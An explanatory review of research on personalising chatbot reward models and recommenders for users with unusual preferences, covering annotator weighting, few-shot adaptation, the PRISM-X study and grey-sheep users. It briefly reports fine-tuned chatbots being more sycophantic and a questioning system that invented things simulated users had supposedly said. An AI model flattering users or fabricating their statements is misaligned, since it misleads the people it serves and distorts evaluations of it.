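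Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would get about three seats on a panel of 145. A quota for religion might give those seats to Jewish participants, but it would not distinguish people who keep separate dishes for meat and dairy from people who don't.

Sana and colleagues compared five versions of Llama. One had no preference training, one was trained on all of PRISM, one was trained on PRISM's US census sample, and the other two were Hard Panel and Soft Panel. The researchers used the results of Collective Constitutional AI, a public-input exercise that Anthropic reported in 2023, as a benchmark. In that exercise, about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography, proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. This produced a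 list of 75 principles. Participants could write their own statements instead of only choosing from options drafted by a language model, but statements that mattered only to a small group were still put to a vote among all participants.

GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the five models' answers by how well they followed it. In the largest version of Llama, Hard Panel beat the model trained on all of PRISM 62 per cent of the time, while Soft Panel beat it only 52 per cent of the time. Hard Panel also beat the model trained on the US census sample 58 per cent of the time. The order was the same in two smaller versions of Llama, with narrower gaps.

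The 62 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of representation. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel objective equals the Hard Panel objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, so better demographic matching doesn't explain why Hard Panel did so much better. The difference may instead come from the amount of data. The panel supplied only 5,737 of the 57,750 comparisons, and all the models trained for the same number of steps. Hard Panel therefore trained on each comparison about 20 times, while the model given all of PRISM trained on each one twice. The two models trained on small datasets both ranked above the two trained on all the comparisons.

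Sana and colleagues also tried fewer training steps for the models that had small datasets, and the ranking did not change. But none of the five models was trained on data from 145 people drawn without quotas, which would have helped to separate the effect of the quotas from that of a small dataset. Soft Panel and the model trained on all of PRISM used the same comparisons, so the 52 per cent is a cleaner estimate of the effect of weighting. The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members came from the US study and 27 came from the UK one. In effect, the researchers assumed that people from other countries could stand in for Americans with the same demographic traits.

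### Deciding whose answers to buy next

Weighting changes how much influence each answer has, but only among answers a developer already has. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider which answers to buy next on a fixed budget. A language model guesses each person's choices from a short profile, more accurately for some people than for others, and the developer can afford to replace only some of the guesses with the person's real answers.

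Their method estimates how much each possible purchase would help, roughly as follows:

gain ∝ s × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here s is the expected error in the guess, which a real answer would remove. The weight w is larger for people in groups the developer wants to favour. U measures how accurate the data about this person already are, where 1 is perfect. When ρ is below 1, the last factor favours people whose preferences the data describe badly, and when ρ is 1, it has no effect. The method buys the answer with the largest gain, updates U for that person, and repeats until the money runs out.

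The method estimates s using three other language models. Suppose the first model gives a 90 per cent chance that Ruth prefers the beef lasagne with cheese sauce, while the other three average 50 per cent. The expected squared error of the first model's guess is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.41. If all four models give 90 per cent for her neighbour, the expected error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. Asking Ruth is therefore worth more than four times as much as asking her neighbour. If U is 0.75 for her and 0.85 for him, setting ρ to −5 increases her advantage by another 59 per cent.

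Ding and colleagues tested the method on four collections of synthetic personas, labelled Africa, Asia, North America and Europe. The personas' preferences were also synthetic, and the dataset's labels served as the real answers. With real answers for 20 per cent of comparisons, the trained policy achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the improvement in average accuracy that collecting every answer would have brought. A recent competing method achieved 50 to 59 per cent, and collecting answers where the first model was least certain achieved 40 to 49 per cent.

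Those ranges include personas whose answers were never available to buy. For the worst-predicted tenth of personas, seen and unseen together, the method achieved between 72 and 105 per cent of the possible improvement. A figure above 100 means the policy did better than one trained on every real answer. The method beat the competing one by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on average and 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst-predicted tenth. The unseen personas came from the same collections as the others, so they may not represent people the data leaves out.

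In a small additional test, 13 people ranked the policies' written answers by how well they suited a persona. The new method's average rank was 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.75 for buying answers at random and 2.31 for buying them all. But the policy trained on all the answers came first more often, 38 per cent of the time against 27 per cent for the new method.

Favouring a particular group changed the data a lot but the trained policy very little. With ρ set to 1, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas directed more than a third of the budget to them and made the data about them 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate. When the researchers trained policies under four combinations of weight and ρ in two of the collections, accuracy for seen personas varied by at most 0.13 points on any measure. Choosing which questions to ask mattered more than choosing whom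 to favour, possibly because a single policy learned from everyone's answers.

The method can also overlook someone whom all the language models misjudge in the same way. If the other three models had also given Ruth a 90 per cent chance of preferring the beef, her estimated error would have been 0.09, the same as her neighbour's, even though the true error would be 0.81 if she always chose the vegetable lasagne. Shared mistakes of this kind are plausible, because Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models gave answers reflecting very similar values. The budget would then go to people the models disagree about.

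## How much a new user must teach a personalised chatbot

A dataset that includes people like Ruth helps her only if the chatbot can detect that she resembles them. A chatbot that treats everyone alike cannot do this, so some newer systems adjust to each user after she compares a few answers or replies to a few questions. The more of her preferences a system has already learned from other people, the less she has to teach it.

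### Mixtures of earlier users

One way to save a newcomer work is to describe her in terms of people the system already knows. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, explain how PAL, a method from 2024, does this. PAL condenses a preference dataset into a small number of prototypes, each a typical set of preferences, and treats every user as a mixture of them. In simplified form, a user's score for an answer is

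score = w(1) × score(1) + w(2) × score(2) + ...

Here score(1) is the first prototype's score for the answer and w(1) is that prototype's share in the mixture. No share can be negative, and the shares add up to 1. For a new user, the prototypes stay fixed and the software only has to find her shares. With four prototypes that means finding three numbers, since the fourth follows from the others, so a few answers might be enough.

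The saving has a drawback. Suppose the dataset has produced two prototypes, a meat-eater and a vegetarian, and the table shows how each scores three dinners. Ruth likes the stew and the vegetable lasagne equally but won't eat beef with cheese.

| | Beef lasagne with cheese | Beef stew | Vegetable lasagne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat-eaters | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Vegetarians | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ruth | 0 | 2 | 2 |

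If the meat-eaters' share in Ruth's mixture is w, the beef lasagne scores 3w and the stew 2w. No value of w puts the stew ahead, because a mixture can't score one dish above another unless at least one of its prototypes does. When Ruth picks the stew over the beef lasagne, the software fits her choice most closely by setting w to 0, where the two dishes tie. This classes her as a vegetarian, so the software stops suggesting the stew, and further answers of the same kind reinforce the mistake.

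A third prototype would help if it ranked the stew above the beef lasagne, but prototypes come from the dataset, and 20 annotators in 1,000 may be too few to produce one. Allowing negative shares partly helps. With a share of −1 for the meat-eaters and none for the vegetarians, the beef lasagne scores −3 and the stew −2, which is the right order. But a green salad that neither group cares about would score 0, so the chatbot would predict that Ruth prefers it to the stew.

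### Questions that place a newcomer

A chatbot can also ask a new user about some of her preferences and infer the rest from those of earlier users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPE that does this. CAPE first uses complete records of earlier users' preferences to learn which preferences tend to go together. It then asks the new user one question at a time, using each answer to update its estimate of what kind of user she is and to choose the next question. After five questions, it predicts all her preferences, including those it never asked about, and passes them to a language model that writes the reply.

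Suppose a new user asks how to treat lower back pain, and that 80 per cent of earlier users with this question were patients and 20 per cent were clinicians. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the clinicians and 10 per cent of the patients wanted anatomical detail. If she says she wants it, the probability that she is a clinician rises from 20 to 69 per cent. If 80 per cent of the clinicians and 10 per cent of the patients also wanted references to clinical trials, the probability that she wants them rises from 24 to 58 per cent, even though the chatbot has not asked her about them.

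The choice of question matters because some answers do little to predict a user's other preferences. If 60 per cent of both clinicians and patients like a friendly tone, a new user's view on tone is harder to predict than her view on anatomy, but knowing it doesn't help to tell which group she belongs to. Under CAPE's best-informed strategy, the chatbot would therefore ask about anatomy. This approach puts people with unusual combinations of preferences at a disadvantage. A patient who is curious about anatomy, for example, will probably get the trial references as well, and has to say that she doesn't want them.

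Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, with 50 simulated users for each problem. Another language model judged how well each reply matched the user's preferences. CAPE's replies scored 80.8 per cent for alignment, against 68.5 per cent for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, and CAPE needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer questions. Most of the gain came from knowing which preferences go together. Adapting the questions to the user's answers saved about one more question.

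That is encouraging for people whose preferences follow the usual patterns. The test shows little about others, because Bose and colleagues removed any criterion that fewer than three users cared about. They also treat each task separately, since someone may want rigour in mathematics and intuition in biology, so a user might have to answer the five questions again for each new kind of task. In an earlier study they cite, 29 per cent of leading chatbots' attempts to ask about preferences led to replies that suited the user worse than a generic one.

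### A starting point that adapts quickly

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, which focuses on the starting point from which a model adapts to each new user. It also scores an answer as a weighted sum of shared components, with separate weights for each user. The main experiments use only two components. The method differs in its training, which repeatedly simulates the arrival of a new user.

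In each rehearsal, the software assigns an annotator the standard starting weights, as if they were a new user. It adjusts the weights once, using a tenth of the annotator's training choices, and checks the result against the other nine tenths. It then changes the starting weights and the shared components in the direction that would have improved that result. This trains the starting weights to be accurate about a person after a small adjustment, rather than accurate about people on average, as in ordinary training.

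A model with a single weight illustrates the difference. Suppose a positive weight favours long answers and a negative one favours short answers. A user then picks a short answer over one that is a unit longer. With a learning rate of 1, the usual update for the Bradley–Terry formula lowers a starting weight of 2 to 1.12, so the model still gives her long answers. A starting weight of 0.5 would fall to −0.12, so that one choice would be enough to switch her to short answers. For users who like long answers, both starting weights already rank the answers correctly. If enough annotators prefer short answers, the rehearsals will favour the lower starting weight.

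Cai and colleagues also wanted to stop the majority from dominating the rehearsals, so they give more weight to annotators about whom the model is still badly wrong after adjusting. The multiplier for each annotator's error L is

1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ)/γ))

where τ is the median error in the batch and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weights differ. If the median is 0.7, an annotator with an error of 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.60 and one with an error of 0.5 gets 0.40. The researchers also tried concentrating on the hardest tenth of annotators, but this lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served users. A likely reason is that, as with filters for inconsistent annotators, the error doesn't distinguish people who contradict themselves from people with rare but steady preferences.

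### What three answers buy

Zhang and colleagues measured how accuracy grows with the number of answers a user has given. Their own system, P-GenRM, supplements prototypes with a marking scheme for each question. A language model takes a few of the user's earlier choices, describes what the user seems to want, and turns that description into the scheme. For one participant, it gave helpfulness 30 points out of 100 when he asked about music, and added 15 points for engaging with philosophy when he asked about moral responsibility. A system like this could in principle write a rule that no earlier user needed. After Ruth chose three menus, for example, it might infer that she keeps kosher, because the general text it was trained on describes kosher kitchens.

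The test used 131 people from Chatbot Arena. The figures are the percentage of pairs of answers in which P-GenRM picked the one the user had preferred.

| Earlier choices by the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Three choices are not much to ask of a new user, but this estimate is generous for several reasons. The 131 people came from a version of the dataset that earlier researchers had filtered to keep users whose choices were especially open to personalisation. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model for each row, so the table doesn't show one system improving as a user teaches it. On PRISM, whose participants are more varied, three choices gave 65.3 per cent.

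An ordinary reward model trained on data from the same population, with no information about the individual user, scored 67.2 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 63.3 per cent on PRISM. With three choices from the user, P-GenRM therefore scored about 5 points higher on one dataset and 2 points higher on the other. With only one or two choices, it scored lower than the ordinary model. A new user who answers one question and then stops could therefore get a worse chatbot than one who answers none.

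Drawing on a small number of similar users helped. P-GenRM can write several marking schemes for the user and average them, do the same for the users most like her, and give the two averages equal weight. On Chatbot Arena, 16 schemes of her own gave 73.9 per cent. Adding eight similar users raised this to 75.9, but adding 16 lowered it to 72.6, presumably because the extra eight were less like her. The judgements of eight similar users without any of her own gave only 66.9 per cent. On PRISM they gave 57.7, well below the ordinary reward model, so even the most similar users in a dataset are a poor substitute for the user's own judgements.

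Cai and colleagues found smaller gains. They tested 1,287 people from PRISM and 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, leaving half of each group out of training. Each unseen Reddit annotator supplied 50 pairs for adaptation, and each unseen PRISM user supplied half of their few conversations. The table shows accuracy on these users' remaining choices. LoRe learns each user's weights on shared components without rehearsing. The Reddit column is for the version in which each training annotator supplied 100 pairs.

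| Unseen users | PRISM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 65.2% | 69.6% |

On PRISM, both older ways of combining shared components did worse than no personalisation. Zhang and colleagues also found that PAL did much worse than an ordinary reward model, though both tests of PAL were run by researchers promoting a rival method. Part of Meta Reward Modeling's 1-point advantage on PRISM comes from a newer underlying model. When Cai and colleagues ran the method on the older model that most of its competitors used, it scored 64.9 per cent, 0.7 points ahead of the single reward model.

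With the older underlying model, the method was right about the lowest-scoring tenth of unseen PRISM users 37.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The figure was 43.9 per cent for the lowest fifth and 53.2 per cent for the lowest half. Without the extra weight for hard-to-learn annotators, the figure for the lowest tenth was 37.2 per cent, so the weighting made little difference.

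Luck could explain most of those low scores. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, which would leave about nine for testing, though that number is a guess. If the model were right 65 per cent of the time for everyone, chance alone would give the lowest tenth of people an average score of about 37 per cent, the lowest fifth 42 and the lowest half 53, which is close to the published figures. Some people surely are harder to serve than others, but a developer can't identify them by ranking users on so few choices, because the people at the bottom would mostly be there by chance.

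### New users and unusual users

Meta Reward Modeling did about as well for people who had no part in its training (65.2 per cent) as for people who had (65.3). As with BLR-HAC's test users, this doesn't show that the method works for people whose preferences aren't represented in the dataset, because Cai and colleagues divided the participants at random. If 20 people in the dataset kept kosher and Ruth was one of those left out of training, about ten of the others would probably still have helped to train the model, so it would have learned from people who shared her diet.

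Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on a different dataset, LaMP-QA, which comes from a question-and-answer website. They gave it three of each user's earlier interactions and had it rank answers from six language models. Its rankings agreed with a reference ranking slightly better than those of a language model many times its size (an average correlation of 0.638 against 0.619). But each correlation compares only six models, so it can only change in steps of 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead in two subject areas and one step behind in the third. The reference ranking also came from language models, and people on a different website don't necessarily have different preferences.

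A proper test trains the system without anyone who has a certain preference, then introduces a user who has it. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, using simulated cars and robot arms instead of chatbots. In the driving task, one user cares only about speed, another about keeping to the right-hand lane, and another about avoiding collisions. In the reaching task, each of four users wants the arm to go to a different place. The researchers trained their system, P3L, on some of these users, then gave it 30 comparisons by a user whose goal was absent from its training.

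P3L finds the main directions in which users' choices vary and keeps each direction together with its opposite. Suppose all the training users wanted the arm to go right. A mixture of their preferences could never move it left, but P3L can, because it weights both directions by how well each explains the newcomer's choices on average. If she always picks the path that ends one unit further left, "left" gets a weight of 0.73 and "right" gets 0.27, so the arm moves left.

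P3L predicted 78 per cent of the newcomer's further choices in the driving task and 94 per cent in the reaching task. These figures rose to 81 and 100 per cent when the training data also identified which annotator had made each choice. VPL, an older method that needs this information, predicted 43 and 42 per cent. VPL is a weak baseline, because in the reaching task it scored only 52 per cent even with familiar users. It is also the only method that Kalra and colleagues compare with P3L for newcomers in their main results. As with BLR-HAC, those results therefore don't show whether pretraining on other people helped an outsider at all.

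In the reaching task, prediction accuracy was 42 per cent with VPL and 94 per cent with P3L, but the average reward for the arm's movements rose only from 19.6 to 22.7. With annotators' identities, the reward was 32.6.

The result shows that a system can adapt to a person whose preferences are missing from its training data. But these newcomers were probably the easiest kind to adapt to. A goal on the left is the reverse of a goal on the right, and combinations of two directions and their opposites can reach any point on a flat surface. Each simulated user also cared about only one thing. Keeping meat apart from dairy isn't the opposite of anything most people want, so a system that had learned only from them would have no preference to reverse. Thirty comparisons is also ten times as many as P-GenRM's users were asked to provide.

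### The same people two years later

Most of these studies measure whether a model can predict a choice, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people like talking to a personalised chatbot. The study brought back 530 PRISM participants, born in 52 countries, about two years after their original ratings. Each person had four conversations, on subjects ranging from anything they liked to their emotional wellbeing, and in each one they talked to four chatbots at once without knowing which was which.

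All four chatbots were versions of Llama. The first was the generic model. The researchers fine-tuned the second on the pooled ratings of everyone in PRISM. The third learned from the same ratings, but it also read a short code for the participant before every message. Much as in PAL, each code is a mixture of components that all the participants share, but it consists of numbers the model learns in training rather than scores for particular answers. The fourth was the generic model with a description of the user in its instructions. Some descriptions gave only the participant's demographic details, while others included a summary of the participant's tastes that GPT-4o had written from their earlier conversations.

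| | Favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on the pool | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Generic with a description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Participants rated the chatbots from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for them. Chatbots given a description of the user were less popular than those that knew nothing about the user. Descriptions with only demographic details did worst, with an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those with a summary of tastes and 65 for the model with individual codes. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and simple instructions, and that the largest commercial chatbots probably make better use of such descriptions.

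About three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning required no knowledge of the individual. The codes added the rest, 1.5 points on the pooled model's rating, but when participants ranked the chatbots after a full conversation, the difference between the pooled model and the one with codes wasn't statistically significant. PRISM's participants had given an average of 46 ratings each, which suggests that a newcomer would have to make far more than three comparisons to get that last quarter.

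An average gain of 1.5 points could mean that everybody gained a little, or that a tenth of the participants gained 15 points and nobody else gained anything. The difference matters for someone like Ruth, because an individual code helps most when the pool describes a person badly. The main results don't separate groups of participants, and few of the groups are large enough to analyse separately. Only nine of the people who returned were Jewish and eight were Muslim, and 47 of the 49 from Africa were born in South Africa.

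The study can't show how much someone outside the data would gain. All the judges had contributed ratings to PRISM, so both fine-tuned models had learned from them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the individual codes added so little. If the judges raised the same subjects as before, the pooled model might already have learned what people who raise those subjects like. The model has no individual code for someone who has never given a rating, so it uses a generic one that represents what the participants had in common.

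What people taught the system seems to have stayed useful. When shown the description of their ideal chatbot that they had written two years earlier, 92 per cent agreed that it still applied, although the share of the group using chatbots daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. They also found methods that learn from ratings or stated preferences more acceptable (an average of 74 out of 100) than methods that infer what someone wants from such things as chat history, personality or demographics (53), even though inference takes less effort from users.

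### Longer and more flattering answers

Participants preferred the fine-tuned models partly because their answers were longer. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the one with a description. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57. At that rate, the extra 49 characters would raise the odds by about 25 per cent over the generic model. The actual increase was 31 per cent for the pooled model and 46 per cent for the one with individual codes. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, but the model with codes kept a significant lead. This suggests that the codes capture something about individuals besides the length of answer they prefer.

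Another language model, scoring on scales from 1 to 10, also judged the fine-tuned models to be half a point more specific, 0.6 points more inclined to act as a friend, and half a point more sycophantic, meaning that they were more likely to flatter users and avoid disagreeing with them. With length held constant, participants' ratings rose by 4.9 points for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy, and 1.1 for friendliness.

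Specific answers are presumably good for people, but flattery may not be. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic chatbots made people less considerate towards others, though their own experiment was too short to detect such effects. Flattery also makes it harder to judge how much a user must teach a chatbot, because a high rating may mean the chatbot has learned what nearly everyone enjoys hearing rather than what that user wants.

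### Simulated users as stand-ins

Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user, as Bose and colleagues did. PRISM-X shows how much researchers lose by simulating users this way. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and description of an ideal chatbot, and had it go through the same experiment.

The simulated users reproduced the group's preferences very well but individuals' preferences poorly. Across the group, they ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real participants, and their strength of preference for each correlated with the participants' at 0.98. But a simulated user's favourite matched the real person's in only 32 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent by chance. When GPT-4o read the real conversations instead of holding its own, the match rose to 40 per cent.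 People aren't perfectly consistent either, but the favourite in their rankings matched the favourite in their ratings 69 per cent of the time.

Part of the explanation is that the simulated users favoured whichever chatbot came first in their instructions. They ranked it best in 45 per cent of trials, and ranked the last one best in only 7 per cent. The researchers shuffled the order each time, so every chatbot benefited equally often and the bias cancelled out of the overall ranking over many trials. In any single trial, though, a chatbot's position could easily matter more than the tastes of the person GPT-4o was imitating. A developer can therefore use simulated users to choose between two methods for the population, but not to find out whether either one suits a particular person.

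Simulated users also tell a chatbot more about themselves than real users do. They wrote long, polished messages, volunteered more about their values, and repeated parts of their profiles word for word, while real people typed short fragments and left the chatbot to infer the rest. A test with such users will tend to underestimate how many questions a chatbot needs to ask. Bose and colleagues guarded against this by having their simulated users answer only what the chatbot asked. When the simulated users were more talkative, the competing system learned to invent things they had supposedly said earlier, and they accepted the inventions.

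Replacing real users with simulated ones is worst for unusual people, because the simulated users were much more alike than the real ones. They tended to bring up universal basic income and remote work, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. The difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most. A language model playing Ruth from her profile would probably mention that she is Jewish, perhaps several times, but might never ask for a recipe that doesn't combine meat and cheese.

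## People who fit no group: recommender systems and shared robot policies

Since the 1990s, recommender systems have used other people's tastes to predict which films, articles or recipes a person will like. This works for most users, but for a few the predictions stay poor no matter how much they use the system. Researchers call these people grey sheep.

### A user who agrees with no one

The usual method, collaborative filtering, starts from ratings. *GroupLens* (1994) describes an early version for Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. It was based on the assumption that readers who had agreed before would agree again. Suppose a recipe website works the same way, and five members have rated dinners from 1 to 5.

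| | Cheeseburger | Roast chicken | Cheese omelette | Tofu curry | Beef stew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Dan | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Ruth | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | ? |

The website measures agreement by the correlation between two members' ratings, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and −1 if they are exact opposites. On the first four recipes, Anna's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with Ben's and negative correlations with everyone else's. The simplest version of the method ignores negative correlations, so it predicts that Anna will give the stew a 5, as Ben did.

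Ruth won't eat meat with cheese, and she can't stand tofu. Her ratings have the same correlation, 0.32, with those of Ben, who also likes chicken, and Carla, who also likes omelettes. The website therefore gives their ratings equal weight and predicts that Ruth would give the stew a 3, the average of Ben's 5 and Carla's 1. She would have given it a 5. If Ben had also given a beef and cheese pie a 5 and Carla had given it a 1, Ruth's predicted rating for the pie would be 3 as well, although she would never eat it.

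Recommender researchers call a new user's lack of ratings "cold start", and *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) treats it as a separate problem from fitting no group. Even if Ruth rated a hundred more recipes, there might still be no other member with similar tastes.

### Where the term comes from

Gras, Brun and Boyer (2017), in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations Provided to Grey Sheep Users?*, credit the definition of grey sheep users to Mark Claypool and five colleagues at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI). Their paper on an online newspaper dates from August 1999, according to WPI's *Information Filtering Publications*. The newspaper's software made one prediction from other readers' ratings and another from the article's content, then combined them using weights it learned for each reader. Ghazanfar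 and Prugel-Bennett (2011), who describe the system in *Fulfilling the Needs of Gray-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems*, thought it required a great deal of memory and time.

Some researchers also use the term "black sheep". According to *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022), grey sheep don't consistently agree or disagree with any group, while black sheep don't agree or disagree with any group at all. Ruth is a grey sheep because she agrees with Ben about chicken and with Carla about omelettes. The review found no mention of either problem in descriptions of current systems for recommending research papers, although most of those systems no longer relied on collaborative filtering alone.

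### How much worse the predictions are

Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett measured the problem on two collections of film ratings, MovieLens and FilmTrust. Gras and colleagues later used a much larger version of MovieLens, leaving out people with fewer than 20 ratings.

| | MovieLens, 2011 | FilmTrust, 2011 | MovieLens, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 943 | 1,214 | 123,053 |
| Grey sheep | 18 (2%) | 157 (13%) | about 7,400 (6%) |
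| Rating scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Error for grey sheep | 0.79 | 1.61 | 1.18 |
| Error for everyone else | 0.77 | 1.46 | 0.78 |

The 2011 figures are average errors, while the 2017 figures are medians of a measure that gives large errors more weight, so the columns can't show whether the gap grew or shrank between the two studies. With only 18 grey sheep in the smaller MovieLens collection, the difference there is well within the margin of error. On FilmTrust, the error was 11 per cent higher for grey sheep, and the software could predict 91 per cent of their ratings, compared with 96 per cent for other users.

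Gras and colleagues found a much larger gap of 51 per cent. The error was at least 1.01 for three quarters of the grey sheep and at most 0.95 for three quarters of the other users. The grey sheep had rated 103 films each on average, so a lack of data doesn't explain the gap. Including them raised the median error for all users only from 0.78 to 0.80.

The size of each group depends on where the researchers drew the line. Gras and colleagues labelled the most unusual 6 per cent of users, judged by how unlikely their ratings were given how others rated the same films. They had introduced this technique in *Identifying Grey Sheep Users in Collaborative Filtering*. A model trained on everyone's ratings will tend to predict such people badly, so some of the gap in accuracy comes from how they were selected. Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett chose the cut-off that gave the lowest error for the remaining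 users, but that error can fall simply because removing the people with the worst predictions lowers the average.

They also claim that large numbers of grey sheep may worsen recommendations for everyone else. Their evidence is that the average error on FilmTrust was 1.48 for all users and 1.46 without the grey sheep. But the average error was 1.61 for the 157 grey sheep and 1.46 for the other 1,057 users, which combine to 1.48. The whole difference therefore comes from leaving the grey sheep out of the average, and the figures show no harm to the other users.

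### Why extra weight did not help

Gras and colleagues used matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering. Their model gives every user and every film a list of 20 numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number and adds up the results. Training looks for the numbers that minimise the total error. Since grey sheep supplied only about 4 per cent of the ratings, a model can fit them badly and still have a low total error.

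Giving grey sheep's ratings more weight, much as Sana and colleagues did with some chatbot annotators, did not clearly improve on equal weighting at any weight tested. The more weight their ratings received, the worse the predictions for them became. Training the model on grey sheep alone raised their median error from 1.18 to 1.27.

A likely reason is that grey sheep don't form a group. If many people in a dataset keep kosher, giving their ratings extra weight helps Ruth because they want what she wants. But giving extra weight to 7,400 people who are each unusual in a different way mostly adds other people's oddities to her predictions. Someone with very unusual taste in comedies may still agree with ordinary viewers about thrillers, so those viewers can be more useful to her than other grey sheep.

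Gras and colleagues got better results by training a separate model for each of 300 of the grey sheep. Each model learned from that person's ratings and those of the ordinary users most similar to them. Predictions were worse than the standard model's with 100 such users, but with 1,500 the median error fell from 1.17 to 1.06, and predictions improved by over 10 per cent for more than half of the grey sheep.

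For the rest, the researchers drew random sets of ordinary users, up to 500 times per person, until one set improved the predictions by at least 10 per cent. They found such a set for 62 per cent of these people, but with so many attempts, some successes were probably luck. Gras and colleagues regard a separate model for every grey sheep as a proof of concept, because thousands of models would be impractical. They suggest looking for grey sheep who could share a model.

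### Sorting robot users into groups

Shared models also appeal to robot makers because someone may have to check each model before anybody can use it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered leg exoskeletons, motorized frames that help the wearer walk. The US rules they cite for medical models include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating all of that for every wearer's own policy would be a heavy burden on the manufacturer. The paper's system, PREC (Preference-based REward Clustering), sorts users into K groups, where the manufacturer chooses K, and trains one policy for each group.

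Users watch short clips of a robot moving and label each clip good or bad. Before using any labels, PREC trains an encoder, a network that summarises movement, on everyone's clips. The encoder learns to predict how the robot's position and motion will change in the next instant from its current state and action, so mistaken labels don't affect its training. The encoder then stays fixed, and each group gets a small reward model that turns the encoder's summaries into scores.

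Like MaxMin-RLHF, PREC then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels and retraining the reward models on the new groups. Suppose one group's model gives a user's three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another's gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.50 and 0.12, so the user joins the first group if both groups started out equally likely.

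If a group shrank to one or two people, its reward model could memorise a handful of noisy labels. To prevent this, PREC trains each group's model on everyone's labels, giving members a weight of 1 and everybody else a weight of 0.05. Kim and colleagues prove that the alternation never makes the fit worse by the measure it optimises, but this doesn't guarantee that it finds the best groups.

The small weight matters more in a small group. With 30 users, the members of a group of six have a total weight of 6 and the other 24 people have 1.2, so outsiders account for a sixth of the training. If Ruth were alone in a group, she would have a weight of 1 and the other 29 people would have a total of 1.45, so even her own reward model would learn mostly from other people.

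### What the simulations found

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker, running "half-cheetah" and four-legged "ant". None of these robots was an exoskeleton. The 30 users were simulated too. Each weighted three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stability and regularity of gait, and called a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5. They labelled 50 clips each for the hopper and the walker and 100 for the others.

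The researchers scored each policy by how well its movements matched its users' own weights, and summarised the scores in three ways. Utilitarian welfare is the average score over all users. Egalitarian welfare is the average for the worst-off 30 per cent, here nine people. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which is lower when scores are unequal. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

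When labels were accurate, PREC with three or five groups scored higher than every other method on all three measures and all four robots. The other methods included a single policy for everyone and a separate policy for each user. PREC's advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels to imitate human error. The scores below are PREC's averages across versions with two, three and five groups.

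| Robot | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.785 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.427 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 |
| Walker | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.572 |

PREC came first but still served some users poorly. For the ant, the worst-off users averaged 0.165, far below the 0.5 at which they would have called a clip good. The small weight for outsiders helped the worst-off, most of all with the walker, where they averaged only 0.364 without it. These comparisons need some caution, because the paper gives one stripped-down version of PREC a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary average of 0.413 for the ant. A geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average of the same scores, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

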